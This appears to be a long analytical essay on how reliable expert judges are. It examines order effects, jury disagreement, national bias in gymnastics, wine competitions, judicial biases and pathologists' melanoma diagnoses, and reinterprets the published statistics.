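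Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, propose a third account, which they call calibration. Judges have to translate what they see into a limited set of grades, and at the start they don't know how good or bad the entrants will be. If a professor gives the first student an A and the next student is far better, both end up with the same grade, whereas a B for the first would have left room for a higher one. If the professor fails the first student, everyone who performs similarly must also fail. Judges who want to be consistent therefore avoid extreme grades until they have seen more of the field.

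Going first can hurt good performers and help bad ones. Unkelbach and Memmert describe experiments in which students and professors graded videos of oral exams, with the same exam shown first to some judges and fifth to others. Good exams got an A 11.5 percent of the time when shown fifth and never when shown first. Poor exams failed 30.6 percent of the time when shown fifth and 22.4 percent when shown first. Because the exams were recordings, the difference has to come from the judges.

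Another of their experiments shows that judges avoid extreme scores because they expect more routines to follow. All the judges scored one gymnastics routine as bad, average or good, but half expected to score seven more. Of that half, 25 percent chose "bad" or "good", compared with 57 percent of the judges who expected just one routine. No judge had seen an earlier routine in the experiment, so memory of the series and comparison within it cannot explain the difference.

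In the score model, calibration lowers a judge's slope at the start of a series, which makes the first few entrants harder to tell apart. A comparison effect that gives every later entrant a bonus changes the offset instead.

Calibration explains the Japanese results better than the other explanations do. The penalty for playing early disappears once the judges have heard several pianists, and it is largest at the advanced levels, where more performances deserve very high scores. Some judges also told the researchers that they marked the first pianists cautiously in case someone better came along. Fatigue is a poor explanation, since scores did not fall later in the day.

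Even so, this explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly. If judges avoided very high and very low scores equally, weak pianists would gain about as much as strong ones lost, and the average in a mixed field would hardly move. At the lower levels the average fell by 0.114 standard deviations, so those judges were probably more reluctant to give high scores than low ones. Testing whether the weakest pianists benefit from playing first would settle this.

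Some of the Japanese competitions also began with rehearsal performances, which judges scored but did not count. These should have helped the judges calibrate, but the first three pianists whose scores counted were still at about the usual disadvantage. This is not a strong test, because the rehearsals added few performances.

### Whether expertise protects judges

Expertise could either weaken or strengthen the effect of order. An expert has a better idea of the range of performances to expect, which should make calibration easier. But Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that experts may also worry more about being inconsistent. In their exam experiments, professors showed the same pattern as students, though only 16 professors took part.

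Haan and colleagues compared juries with the public using 70 of the national contests that choose Eurovision entries, 44 decided by juries and 26 by telephone votes. In a final with 11 songs, going last instead of first was worth about 2.5 places when the public voted but, by their estimates, only about 0.6 places when a jury did. Calculated from their published test statistics, the jury effect is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so these juries may have had no order bias.

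Because jurors may have heard the songs before, Haan and colleagues looked at 17 other finals in which the public had already heard them in televised semi-finals. The public's order effect was just as large.

It is less clear that expertise made the difference. The juries and the public judged different contests, mostly in different countries, and the researchers could not confirm that every national final used a random draw. Some jurors also had little claim to be called experts. At Eurovision itself, a 1966 rule called for juries of representative members of the public, and the rules from 1988 barred people with an interest in the music industry. If the national juries were similar, the comparison may reflect careful listening more than specialist knowledge.

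Antipov and Pokryshevskaya made a better comparison. In the Eurovision finals from 2009 to 2012, juries of five music professionals and the public ranked the same songs, and the running order was random. This table shows the advantage of going last over going first, as a share of the distance from the bottom to the top of the ranking.

| Contests | Public | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| National finals, different contests for each group (Haan and colleagues) | 25% | 6% |
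| Eurovision finals 2009–2012, same songs (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya) | 21% | 14% |

The professionals again did better than the public, but the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. With only 101 songs, the study could also have missed a real difference. Expertise may reduce the effect of order somewhat, but these results don't show that it removes the effect.

Further experience seems to make little difference to the order effect. Asakawa and colleagues found that the effect was about the same whether judges had taught for many years or few, and whether or not they were professional pianists. All the judges were qualified musicians, so this doesn't rule out a difference between experts and novices.

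Asakawa and colleagues also tried warning the judges at some of the 2023 competitions, using a leaflet and a short video that explained how much the first three pianists usually lose. About a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had gone back and changed the first pianist's score, but the warning did not clearly reduce the effect overall. It seemed to remove about half of the effect at the advanced levels, but that result was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed those levels separately. The researchers randomised the warning by date and had only seven dates, so the trial was weaker than its thousands of pianists suggest.

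Drawing lots gives everyone the same chance of a bad slot, but somebody still gets it. Adding jurors doesn't solve the problem either, because they all hear the same pianist first. Where there are recordings, each juror can hear them in a different order, much as testers swap the order of the two answers they show to an AI judge. Live contests have fewer options. At Eurovision the juries vote on a dress rehearsal, so Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest reversing the running order there. Songs that come early for the public would then come late for the jury, and the two biases would partly cancel.

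## Panels of experts who disagree

Jurors at a live competition all hear the pianists in the same order, so their disagreements are easier to explain by severity, taste or error on the day than by order. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara score the same three pianists. Anna gives them 18, 15 and 12 points, Ben gives 14, 11 and 8, and Clara gives 12, 15 and 18. Ben is more severe than Anna, scoring each pianist four points lower, but he hears the same differences between them. Clara is as generous as Anna on average but ranks the pianists in reverse. Her taste may differ from theirs, or she may have made mistakes that evening, and only repeat scores could show which.

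When each judge on a panel scores every item once, the judges' averages show how severe each one is, but the scores don't separate taste from error. Errors average out as the panel grows. Differences in taste do too, but the result still reflects the typical taste of the people the organisers invite.

### The 1960 Chopin jury

In the first stage of the 1960 Chopin competition, 28 jurors rated 77 pianists playing one of Chopin's polonaises, on a scale from 0 to 25. Manturzewska analysed all 2,156 ratings. The pianist in 72nd place received scores from 1 to 16, and the pianist in fourth place received scores from 14, a fair mark, to the maximum of 25. At least one juror gave a 22 to a pianist in the weakest quarter of the field.

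The jurors differed greatly in severity. One gave the 77 pianists an average of 10 points, and another gave them an average of 21. A score of 15 placed a pianist eighth on one juror's list, 24th on another's and 65th on a third's.

Converting scores to ranks removes these differences, because every juror then assigns the same places from 1 to 77. But the range of individual verdicts among the best and worst quarters of the pianists fell surprisingly little, from 80 to 75 percent of the scale. That range is a crude measure, since each quarter contains over 500 verdicts and one eccentric juror can widen it.

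Kendall's W is a better measure of agreement. It is the variance of the pianists' total ranks divided by the largest possible variance, which would occur if all the jurors gave the pianists the same ranks. W runs from 0 to 1, and for this jury it was 0.61. If severity had been the main source of disagreement, W would have been close to 1, because a juror's severity doesn't affect the order in which they rank the pianists. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from taste and error.

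Manturzewska also reports an average correlation between jurors of 0.596. This is the same result in another form, since for *m* jurors ranking the same pianists:

average rank correlation = (*m* × W − 1) / (*m* − 1) = (28 × 0.61 − 1) / 27 = 0.596

Both figures are far above what random ranking would produce. Manturzewska concludes that the jurors' shared criteria explain only about a third of the variance, and that differences between jurors or groups of jurors explain the rest.

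A third is probably too low. It looks like the square of the correlation (0.596² is 0.36), which measures how well one juror's ranking predicts another's. Both rankings contain taste and error, so the prediction suffers twice. In the score model, if jurors have equal slopes and independent errors, the correlation itself is the share that they have in common:

correlation = variance of shared quality / (variance of shared quality + variance of taste and error)

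That puts the shared part at about 60 percent. The raw scores give a similar estimate. All 2,156 have a standard deviation of 5.01, so their variance is about 25. The jurors' scores for a pianist in the middle of the field had a variance of about 12. If that was typical, just over half of the total variance came from differences between the pianists.

Manturzewska's main conclusion still holds after the correction. One juror's rating is a poor measure of how well somebody plays, even when the juror is among the most respected musicians in the world. The average of 28 jurors' ratings is much better, and by the standard formula it would correlate at about 0.98 with the average from another 28 similar jurors. PAP also describes the jury's average as a reliable indicator of quality, although individual scores varied widely.

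The condition "of the same kind" matters because the jurors' disagreements were not all random. Manturzewska grouped the jurors whose scores correlated most and found six clusters, which seemed partly to follow nationality. For example, German and Austrian jurors clustered together, as did Scandinavians. The two largest clusters mixed Poles, Soviets and Czechoslovaks with others, and Manturzewska suspected that personality and different schools of interpretation had influenced these.

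This is some, but not strong, evidence of shared taste. Cluster analysis finds groups in any data, and these groups did not divide neatly by region. The Scandinavian cluster included the juror from China, and an American shared a cluster with a Yugoslav.

### How gymnastics scores its judges

Gymnastics has far more data and a detailed rulebook, the Code of Points, which lists the deductions for each fault. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) describe the system they built for the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) to evaluate its judges. They used data from 21 international competitions from 2013 to 2016, including the Rio Olympics.

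The system uses the median of the panel's marks in place of a routine's true score, because a single extreme or dishonest mark barely moves the median. It estimates each judge's error as the distance between their mark and the median.

The same error can be ordinary on one routine and terrible on another. In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical error (the standard deviation of judges' marks around the median) is 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0, 0.24 at 8.0, 0.15 at 9.0 and only 0.09 at 9.5. It also depends on the apparatus, and the pommel horse is harder to judge than the vault. The system therefore divides each error by the typical error for that apparatus and level:

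marking score = (judge's mark − panel median) / typical error

A judge who scores a 7.0 routine 0.3 points too high gets a marking score of about 1. The same error on a 9.5 routine gives a marking score of about 3.3. To rate a judge overall, the system squares these scores, averages them and takes the square root. A perfect judge would get 0 and an average one about 1, on any apparatus.

Most of the judges in the data held the FIG's highest certificate, yet some were clearly more accurate than others. The main finding of the later journal version, *Judging the judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2021), is the gap between the best and worst judges in both accuracy and national bias.

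The FIG tried to pick the best judges by hand, and gave these "reference judges" extra weight when their marks differed strongly from the panel's. In every discipline that used them, they were either indistinguishable from ordinary panel judges or worse. Mercier and Heiniger recommended removing the extra weight.

In artistic gymnastics, women judge almost all the women's events and men almost all the men's, and the female judges' marks were about 15 percent more accurate. Male judges have to cover six apparatus and receive less training, while female judges cover four. Covering more apparatus could make the men less accurate, but men's routines also contain more elements, which may make them harder to judge. In trampoline, where male and female judges have the same training and the same task, women were still more accurate, though by less. Breadth could therefore explain only part of the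 gap in artistic gymnastics.

The FIG also used to check whether judges put gymnasts in the right order. Mercier and Heiniger tested this check by simulating 1,000 average judges at the Rio final in men's floor exercise. Depending on how they weighted mistakes, the ranking measure either duplicated the marking score or penalized good judges who made an error at a bad moment. Rankings also don't show how severe a judge is, which the FIG wants to know. A judge who is always too generous may get the order right but is still misapplying the Code.

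The marking score measures a judge's distance from colleagues, so an accurate judge on an inaccurate panel scores badly, and no weighting can fix this. The problem should matter less over hundreds of routines and many different panels, unless most judges make the same mistake. Careful video review after the competition would be a better standard, as long as the reviewers don't know the original marks.

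### National bias

A judge who marks a compatriot above the panel median may be favouring the compatriot or may be generous to everyone. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, subtracted each judge's usual severity before estimating the bonus for compatriots. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, counted 34 studies of favouritism toward compatriots and found that half did not adjust for severity.

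The table shows the average bonus as a multiple of the typical error.

| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Trampoline | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The figures for acrobatic gymnastics, trampoline and the rhythmic finalists are indistinguishable from zero. The bias is moderate elsewhere. Braeunig reports a similar range across sports, with bias equal to 13 to 50 percent of the spread in judges' marks for the same performance.

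Heiniger and Mercier interpret the larger figures for finalists as judges favoring compatriots more when the stakes are higher, but a constant bonus could also explain them. A bonus of 0.43 typical errors on a men's routine worth 8.0 is about 0.10 points, and so is a bonus of 0.68 typical errors on a finalist's routine worth 9.0. Judges' typical error is smaller for better gymnasts, so the same tenth of a point is a larger multiple of it. That tenth still matters more in a final, where the gaps between gymnasts are narrow.

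Averages also hide large differences between judges. For some judges, the estimated bias was two to three times the typical error. South Korean judges in men's artistic gymnastics averaged 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but much of the difference came from one very generous South Korean judge and two unusually harsh Dutch judges.

Heiniger and Mercier tested whether the bias changed results by removing the marks that judges had given to compatriots and recalculating the rankings. The order changed in 42 percent of the all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus, and one podium changed. These figures overstate the effect of bias, since dropping any judge's mark would reorder some gymnasts who were nearly tied. Removing randomly chosen marks would have given a fairer comparison.

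They found no sign that judges marked down their compatriots' closest rivals. According to Braeunig, the 2021 version did find this bias in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but the effect was only 5 to 7 percent of the spread in marks.

### Agreement on the best performances

Judges' errors also shrink near the top of the scale in sports other than gymnastics. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, a companion paper with the same main title, applied the method to more than 700,000 marks from eight sports, including diving, figure skating and ski jumping. In seven of them, judges disagreed most about mediocre performances and less as performances approached perfection. In sports where many attempts fail, such as diving and snowboarding, they also agreed about the worst performances.

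This is probably because judges start from a perfect score and deduct for faults. An excellent routine has few faults to miss, and an aborted one has little to judge. A middling routine has many small faults, and one judge may notice some that another misses.

Marks could also be closer together near the top of the scale because nobody can give more than the maximum. This can't be the whole explanation, since the gymnastics data contain no marks close to 10. Dressage, the eighth sport, has a maximum score too, yet its judges disagreed more as the riding improved from average to very good. Heiniger and Mercier think the judges have no common idea of what good dressage is, perhaps because the guidelines are vague.

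Judging by Manturzewska's figures, the Chopin jurors do not seem to have argued most about the best pianists, although they might be expected to, since piano playing seems closer to dressage than to diving.

| Pianist's place | Average score | Range of scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 21.51 | 18–25 | 2.37 |
| 4th | 19.42 | 14–25 | 2.56 |
| 34th | 15.07 | 8–22 | 3.46 |
| 65th | 10.42 | 3–16 | 3.20 |

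The jurors' scores were about 45 percent more spread out for the middling pianist than for the winner of the stage. With 28 jurors, chance alone would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in twenty. The maximum score of 25 probably also limited the spread of the winner's scores. The scores for these four pianists therefore only weakly support the sports pattern, though they look nothing like dressage scores.

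Judges agree more closely on the best performances, which makes it easier to separate two top performers who differ by a given amount. If two routines differ by 0.1 points, a gymnastics judge with the typical error would rank the better one first about 78 percent of the time when scores are near 9.5, but only 62 percent of the time when they are near 8.0. However, top performers often differ by less. Mercier and Heiniger note that vaulters are no easier to rank even though vault judges are among the most accurate, because so many vaulters do the same jumps about equally well.

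### Thirteen wine competitions

Wine judges seem to disagree most about the best wines. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) tracked more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47 percent won at least one gold medal, but 84 percent of those gold medallists won nothing in another competition. The Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* reports that the results dated from 2003 and that one competition organiser called the findings "hogwash".

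These percentages sound worse than they are. Even a very good wine, if it had a 25 percent chance of winning nothing at each competition, would have a 68 percent chance of winning nothing in at least one of four further competitions. Entering more competitions also raises the chance of a gold. If every wine had a 12 percent chance of gold at each competition, 47 percent of those entered in five would win at least one.

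Hodgson's finding that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another is more damaging. If the panels had shared a standard of excellence, a gold at one competition should have made a gold at another more likely. The comparison doesn't show whether the panels had different tastes or were just inconsistent, because each competition had different judges and the wines were up against different rivals. It also covers only gold medals, and panels could agree about which wines are faulty and still choose their golds almost independently. That would fit Hodgson's earlier result that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

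A wine judge can deduct points for a fault, but above a certain level a wine can be good in many ways, so there is no single standard of perfection as there is in diving.

Bodington (2025) points out in *Wine Stars & Bars* that a panel's total can be the same whether its judges agree completely or give apparently random scores. A wine that four judges all score at 85 gets the same total as one they score at 70, 75, 95 and 100, but another panel would be likely to repeat only the first result.

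### Juries and audiences

Many classical music competitions award an audience prize alongside the jury's ranking. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023), in *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*, collected data on 370 editions of such competitions from 1979 to 2021, with 2,007 finalists. The audience and the jury heard the same musicians in the same hall, and the audience voted while the jury deliberated.

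The jury and the audience chose the same winner 38 percent of the time. With between five and six finalists on average, random choices would match about 18 percent of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.24. Almost 30 percent of audience prizes went to the jury's second choice, 13 percent to its third, and about 14 percent to finalists the jury had not ranked. Agreement on the winner was lowest for piano, at 27 percent.

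Asmat and colleagues then looked at finalists who reached the final of a later competition. Winners of the audience prize were 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points more likely than the others to take first prize there, but having won the jury's first prize did not help predict later wins. Since expert juries also award the later prizes, the amateur audience was apparently better than the previous jury at predicting what the next jury would like.

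The evidence is only suggestive, because the audience effect was marginally significant. The strongest first-prize winners may also stop competing because they no longer need prizes, which would leave weaker ones in the data. Asmat and colleagues found that first-prize winners were no less likely than others to reach a later final. This eases the concern about how many winners return, but it doesn't show whether the strongest ones do.

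The result also doesn't show that an individual listener judges better than an individual juror. A jury usually has 7 to 13 members and an audience may have hundreds, so random error and unusual tastes average out much better in the audience. Passarotto, Altenmüller and Müllensiefen (2023), in *Music Performance Assessment*, found that non-experts' combined ratings were about as reliable as experts', but only with more raters. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.786. Competition audiences are also full of devoted fans, agents and concert promoters, who know far more than a typical member of the public.

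Bias may account for some of the jury's poor record. Women were about four percentage points less likely than men to win first prize, and musicians from the host country were about eight points less likely than foreigners. Neither group was at a clear disadvantage for the audience prize. The result for local musicians is the reverse of the favouritism in gymnastics, but it may not be bias, since travel is expensive and perhaps only the strongest foreigners make the trip. If local finalists are weaker and audiences favour them slightly, the two effects would cancel and the audience would look neutral.

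### Whether the disagreement is only taste

A defender of expert panels can reply that disagreement is not a defect, because two jurors who value different things in Chopin can both be right. Asmat and colleagues concede that whether Martha Argerich or Maurizio Pollini is the better pianist is a matter of taste, so they stop short of calling the juries' preferences unjustified.

Taste is a weak explanation for disagreement among gymnastics judges. The Code of Points leaves little room for taste in marking execution, yet judges still differ, and Heiniger and Mercier cite research showing that even experienced judges miss many faults. Taste should matter more in the artistry marks given in aerobic and acrobatic gymnastics. But these vary with the level of performance in almost the same way as execution marks, so either taste has little effect on them or judges have learned to mark artistry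 by rule.

When judges taste the same wine more than once, their personal taste can be roughly separated from error. Ashton's averages for reliability and consensus imply that about 34 percent of the variation in a judge's scores is shared with other judges, 16 percent is stable personal taste and 50 percent is error.

The music data can't be split in the same way, because no juror in the 1960 Chopin jury or in the 370 later editions scored the same performance twice under competition conditions. Repeat scores would not settle everything either, because some disagreement is tactical and would still look exactly like taste. Sosnowska (2022) describes the 2016 Wieniawski violin competition, where a newspaper wrote of a "war of jurors". The final used a points system based on rankings, under which a juror can help a favourite by marking down a rival.

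How to choose a jury depends on whether jurors disagree mostly because of error or because of taste. About 40 percent of the variation in the Chopin jurors' rankings was not shared. If most of that was error, 28 jurors from a single conservatory would have done as well as 28 from around the world. If most of it was taste, the jurors from the conservatory would have agreed with one another far more and given first place to whoever played the way they teach.

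## Specialists and non-specialists given the same material

A jury from one conservatory and an international jury may differ in taste, but both consist of experts. To find out what expertise adds, researchers have to give the same items to specialists and non-specialists. Comparing the two groups' average scores shows only which group is harsher, so the better studies also measure consistency or accuracy.

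### Trumpet recordings

In 1975 the music education researcher Harold Fiske had seven brass specialists and a similar group of other musicians rate the same trumpet performances for intonation, rhythm, interpretation, technique and overall quality. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the five. Fiske then regrouped the judges into wind players and the rest, and found a difference only for technique.

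That one difference may be due to chance, since ten independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive about 40 percent of the time. The lack of other differences is also weak evidence that the two groups rate alike. With seven judges in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference in average ratings only if that difference is more than one and a half times the spread between judges.

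In *Influence of Primary Performance Instrument and Education Level on Music Performance Evaluation* (Hewitt, 2007), 423 middle school, high school and college musicians rated six trumpet performances by junior high school students. Playing a brass instrument had very little influence on the ratings, except those for melodic accuracy. Education level mattered more, with the younger students often giving lower ratings than the college students, by an amount that varied with the performance. Greater severity alone would lower every rating by about the same amount, so the younger students probably also heard the differences between the players differently.

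Playing the same instrument seems to affect consistency more. *Internal Consistency of Performance Evaluations as a Function of Music Expertise* (Kinney, 2009) reports that Fiske found in 1977 that brass players judging trumpet performances were more consistent with themselves than other musicians were. Knowing more music theory and history did not make judges more reliable. If both of Fiske's results hold, closeness to the instrument reduces a judge's random error without making the judge more severe or lenient.

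Kinney tested consistency with hidden repeats. Listeners heard 45 short keyboard recordings, 15 of which were exact repeats, and rated each one from 1 to 7 for accuracy and for expression. The table shows the average correlation between a listener's two ratings of the same recording.

| Listeners | Number | Accuracy | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no training beyond ordinary school lessons | 28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
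| Students who had been in a high school band, orchestra or choir | 35 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Undergraduate music majors | 42 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Like the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, this correlation depends on both discrimination and random error. When judges rate everything twice, a correlation of *r* corresponds to an index of about (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*). For accuracy, the index is 4.3 for the music majors and 1.2 for the untrained students. A listener who could not tell the recordings apart would average about 1, so the untrained students were close to guessing.

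Training also helped with unfamiliar music. Two of the three pieces were well-known tunes such as *Amazing Grace*, and the third was a piano piece that most of the students did not know. On the unfamiliar piece, the consistency of accuracy ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 in the two less trained groups, but by only 0.02 among the music majors.

Raters with more training also distinguished more between accuracy and expression. On the familiar pieces, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.85 among untrained students and 0.32 among graduate students and faculty. The untrained students may have based both ratings on one general impression.

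These effects are large, but they come from comparing musicians with people who have little or no musical training. A music major who plays the violin is also a generalist when judging a trumpet performance. Only Fiske's 1977 result is about that kind of generalist, and it concerns a single instrument.

Wapnick and colleagues compared pianists with other musicians, using recordings from an international piano competition and 227 evaluators. Here the pianists were more lenient. Some evaluators saw video as well as hearing the sound, which raised the ratings given by non-pianists but not those given by pianists. The pianists may have paid more attention to the sound and less to how the playing looked. The two groups did not differ significantly in how closely their members agreed.

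None of this shows which group judged better, because there is no correct rating for a performance. The pianists may have been generous because they heard merits that the others missed, or because they knew how hard the pieces were to play. Many music studies use experts' ratings as the standard of accuracy, but this can't test whether experts judge better because it assumes they do.

### Bankruptcy judges and irrelevant facts

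Legal cases often have no agreed right answer either, but some facts clearly should not affect the outcome. Researchers can change one of those facts and see whether the decision changes.

In *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2007) gave five hypothetical cases to 113 US bankruptcy judges at a conference. These judges deal almost entirely with bankruptcy, and most practised in the field before joining the bench. Different judges read different versions of each case.

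In one case, judges had to set a new interest rate on a bankrupt debtor's loan. The Supreme Court had ruled that the rate should be the prime rate plus an allowance for risk, so the original rate had no direct relevance. Some judges read that the parties agreed the original rate was irrelevant. The others read the same text with the rate, 21 percent, included. Judges who saw the number set an average rate of 7.13 percent, compared with 6.33 percent for the rest. Psychologists call this movement of an estimate toward a number people have just seen anchoring.

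Another case tested framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The judges chose between liquidating a company, which would certainly repay $200,000 of its $600,000 in unsecured debt, and keeping it open, which had a one-in-three chance of repaying everything. Half the judges read the options in terms of debt repaid, and the others in terms of debt left unpaid.

| What differed between versions | Result |
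|---|---|
| The original interest rate of 21 percent appeared or did not | Average new rate of 7.13 or 6.33 percent |
| The options described debt paid or debt left unpaid | 91.8 or 73.3 percent chose the certain repayment |
| The debtor lost an inheritance by acting or by failing to act | No significant difference |
| The debtor had a typically Black or typically white name | Judges cancelled $47,106 or $48,506 of student debt on average |
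| The debtor apologised or did not | No significant difference |
| The debtor had worked as a gravedigger (a reminder of death) or in a pizza restaurant | No significant difference |

The interest rate had only a marginally significant effect, while framing had a clearer one. The study found no clear difference by race, which is reassuring, but the estimate is imprecise. Judging by the published test statistic, the study could have missed a difference of up to $13,000 on a debt of about $84,000.

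Rachlinski and colleagues compared the bankruptcy judges with generalists, using their earlier experiments on 167 federal magistrate judges, who hear many kinds of case. An irrelevant number moved the magistrates' damage awards by 0.41 standard deviations and the bankruptcy judges' interest rates by 0.37. Framing shifted the magistrates' choices by 15 percentage points and the bankruptcy judges' by 18.5.

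The estimated effects are similar, as the researchers say, but the true anchoring effect for the bankruptcy judges could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.75 standard deviations. The specialists may therefore have been much less or much more susceptible than the magistrates. The two groups also read different cases. The magistrates valued pain and suffering and assessed settlements, where no formula limits the answer.

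The researchers did not test the magistrates in the same way on the four facts that made no difference, so those facts are not evidence for specialisation. The closest comparison is an older experiment in which municipal judges who had just written about their own death set an average bail of $450, compared with $50 for the others. But writing about one's own death is a much stronger reminder of death than reading that a debtor used to dig graves.

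Rachlinski and colleagues found no sign that judges with more years on the bench did better on anything they tested, as we would expect if specialisation gradually taught judges to ignore irrelevant facts. One reason may be that judges rarely learn whether an irrelevant number influenced them. Experts who avoid a common error usually do so because their profession has a rule against it. Civil engineers, for example, add a safety margin to their own estimates, and the Supreme Court's formula may have limited the anchor's effect on the interest rate to 0.8 of a percentage point.

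The study did find a possible drawback of specialisation. Republican judges cancelled an average of $34,323 of the student debt, and Democratic judges $50,972. The researchers had generally found no party differences among the other judges. They suggest that a specialist's decisions are easier to predict from political views, because the specialist decides the same kind of dispute every time. A government could then influence a whole area of law by choosing who sits on one court. This idea needs more evidence, because only 25 of the judges were Republicans and party made no difference in the case with the apology.

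It is also unclear how specialised bankruptcy judges are. Gouzoules argues in *The Bankruptcy Judge and the Generalist Tradition* (2026) that they specialise in procedure but remain generalists in substance. If so, the bankruptcy judges and the magistrates differed less than their titles suggest, and finding similar biases in both is weaker evidence that specialisation makes no difference. Gouzoules adds that a handful of bankruptcy judges now handle a disproportionate number of reorganisations of large companies. Comparing them with other bankruptcy judges on the same reorganisation case would be a better test, because the two groups do the same job and differ mainly in how narrow their caseloads are.

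### Administrative law judges

Administrative law judges decide disputes for government agencies, and most hear only one kind of case. In *The "Hidden Judiciary"*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) thought these judges might rely less on intuition than generalists do, because they see similar cases repeatedly and get more feedback from their agencies, which often review their decisions.

Researchers gave questionnaires to 142 administrative law judges at two conferences. One part was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The administrative law judges averaged 1.33 correct answers out of three, which is not significantly different from the 1.23 that 252 generalist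 trial judges in Florida had averaged. Both groups answered the same questions, so the comparison is direct, but the questions have nothing to do with either group's field. The result shows that the specialists are not more reflective in general, and leaves open whether they reason better about their own cases.

In an anchoring experiment, the judges set damages for a worker whose manager had abused her for being Mexican and then fired her. The worker mentioned a similar case on a television show. The median award was $6,250 when the materials omitted the amount the person on the show had received, and $50,000 when they gave it as $415,300. Some judges also had to explain their award and expected someone to review it, but this did not clearly reduce the effect.

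The median rose eightfold, but most of these specialists were working outside their field. Of the 103 judges at the conference where the experiment was run, only four listed discrimination or human rights among the cases they normally hear. A judge of parking disputes or building permits may have no idea what mental anguish is worth, and so have little to rely on except the television show. The experiment may therefore show how specialists behave when they have to act as generalists.

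The framing experiment has a similar problem and a small sample. The judges assessed a landlord who charged tenants $2,050 for one method of payment and either $50 more or $50 less for another. Eight of 17 judges called the difference unfair when the landlord described it as a surcharge for using a credit card, but only 1 of 21 did when it was a discount for paying by cash or cheque.

These experiments give decent evidence that specialist judges are susceptible to common biases. The experiments can't show whether specialists are better at telling close cases apart, because no case had a correct decision to compare with the judges' answers. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that specialists may still know the law better.

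### Skin biopsies and a reference diagnosis

Diagnosis comes closer to having a right answer. The physician Joann Elmore had a skin biopsy that received three different readings, from benign to invasive melanoma (a skin cancer that has begun to grow into deeper tissue). This inspired a large study of how pathologists diagnose melanocytic lesions (growths of pigment cells, such as moles and melanomas).

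Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) recruited 187 pathologists from ten US states for *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. Each examined 48 of 240 biopsies, using the same glass slides as the others in their group. At least eight months later, 118 of them examined slides from the same set again, in a new order and without knowing they had seen them before. Three experienced dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise in skin) examined every slide independently, then agreed on a reference diagnosis for each.

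The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment they call for. When pathologists read a lesion a second time, they put it in the same class 67 percent of the time. Two different pathologists agreed 55 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.57 and 0.42.

Those averages combine classes with very different results. Pathologists repeated 77 percent of their class I diagnoses, which are mostly ordinary moles, and 83 percent of their class V diagnoses, which are thicker melanomas. They repeated only 35 percent of their class II diagnoses, which include moderately abnormal moles. Agreement with the reference diagnosis was also lowest for the middle classes, at 25 percent for class II, 40 percent for class III and 43 percent for class IV.

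*Pathologist Characteristics Associated with Accuracy and Reproducibility of Melanocytic Skin Lesion Interpretation* (Elder, Piepkorn and colleagues, 2018) uses the same data to compare specialists with general pathologists. Of the 187 pathologists, the 74 with board certification or fellowship training in dermatopathology matched the reference diagnosis 60 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the 113 general pathologists. The specialists' advantage in reproducibility was smaller, at 70 percent against 65 percent.

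Measuring only consistency would therefore have missed most of the benefit of training. The general pathologists repeated 65 percent of their diagnoses on a second reading, but only 47 percent were right. If those who did both readings were typical of the group, at least 18 percent of the group's diagnoses were wrong and were repeated. For the dermatopathologists, the minimum is 10 percent.

### The ambiguous middle

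*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) split the results by training and class. This table shows how often each group matched the reference diagnosis. The dermatopathologists' figure for class I is calculated from the totals for all pathologists and for the general pathologists.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | General pathologists | Dermatopathologists | Difference |
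|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 93.5% | 90.3% | −3.2 |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 20.7% | 30.7% | 10.0 |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the surface layer | 32.9% | 51.9% | 19.0 |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 33.8% | 56.5% | 22.7 |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 70.6% | 74.3% | 3.7 |

The two groups performed about equally on the clearest lesions, but the specialists did much better on the ambiguous ones, as one would expect if breadth made evaluators worse at hard cases. The specialists' advantage was smaller in class II, where even most specialists disagreed with the reference diagnosis.

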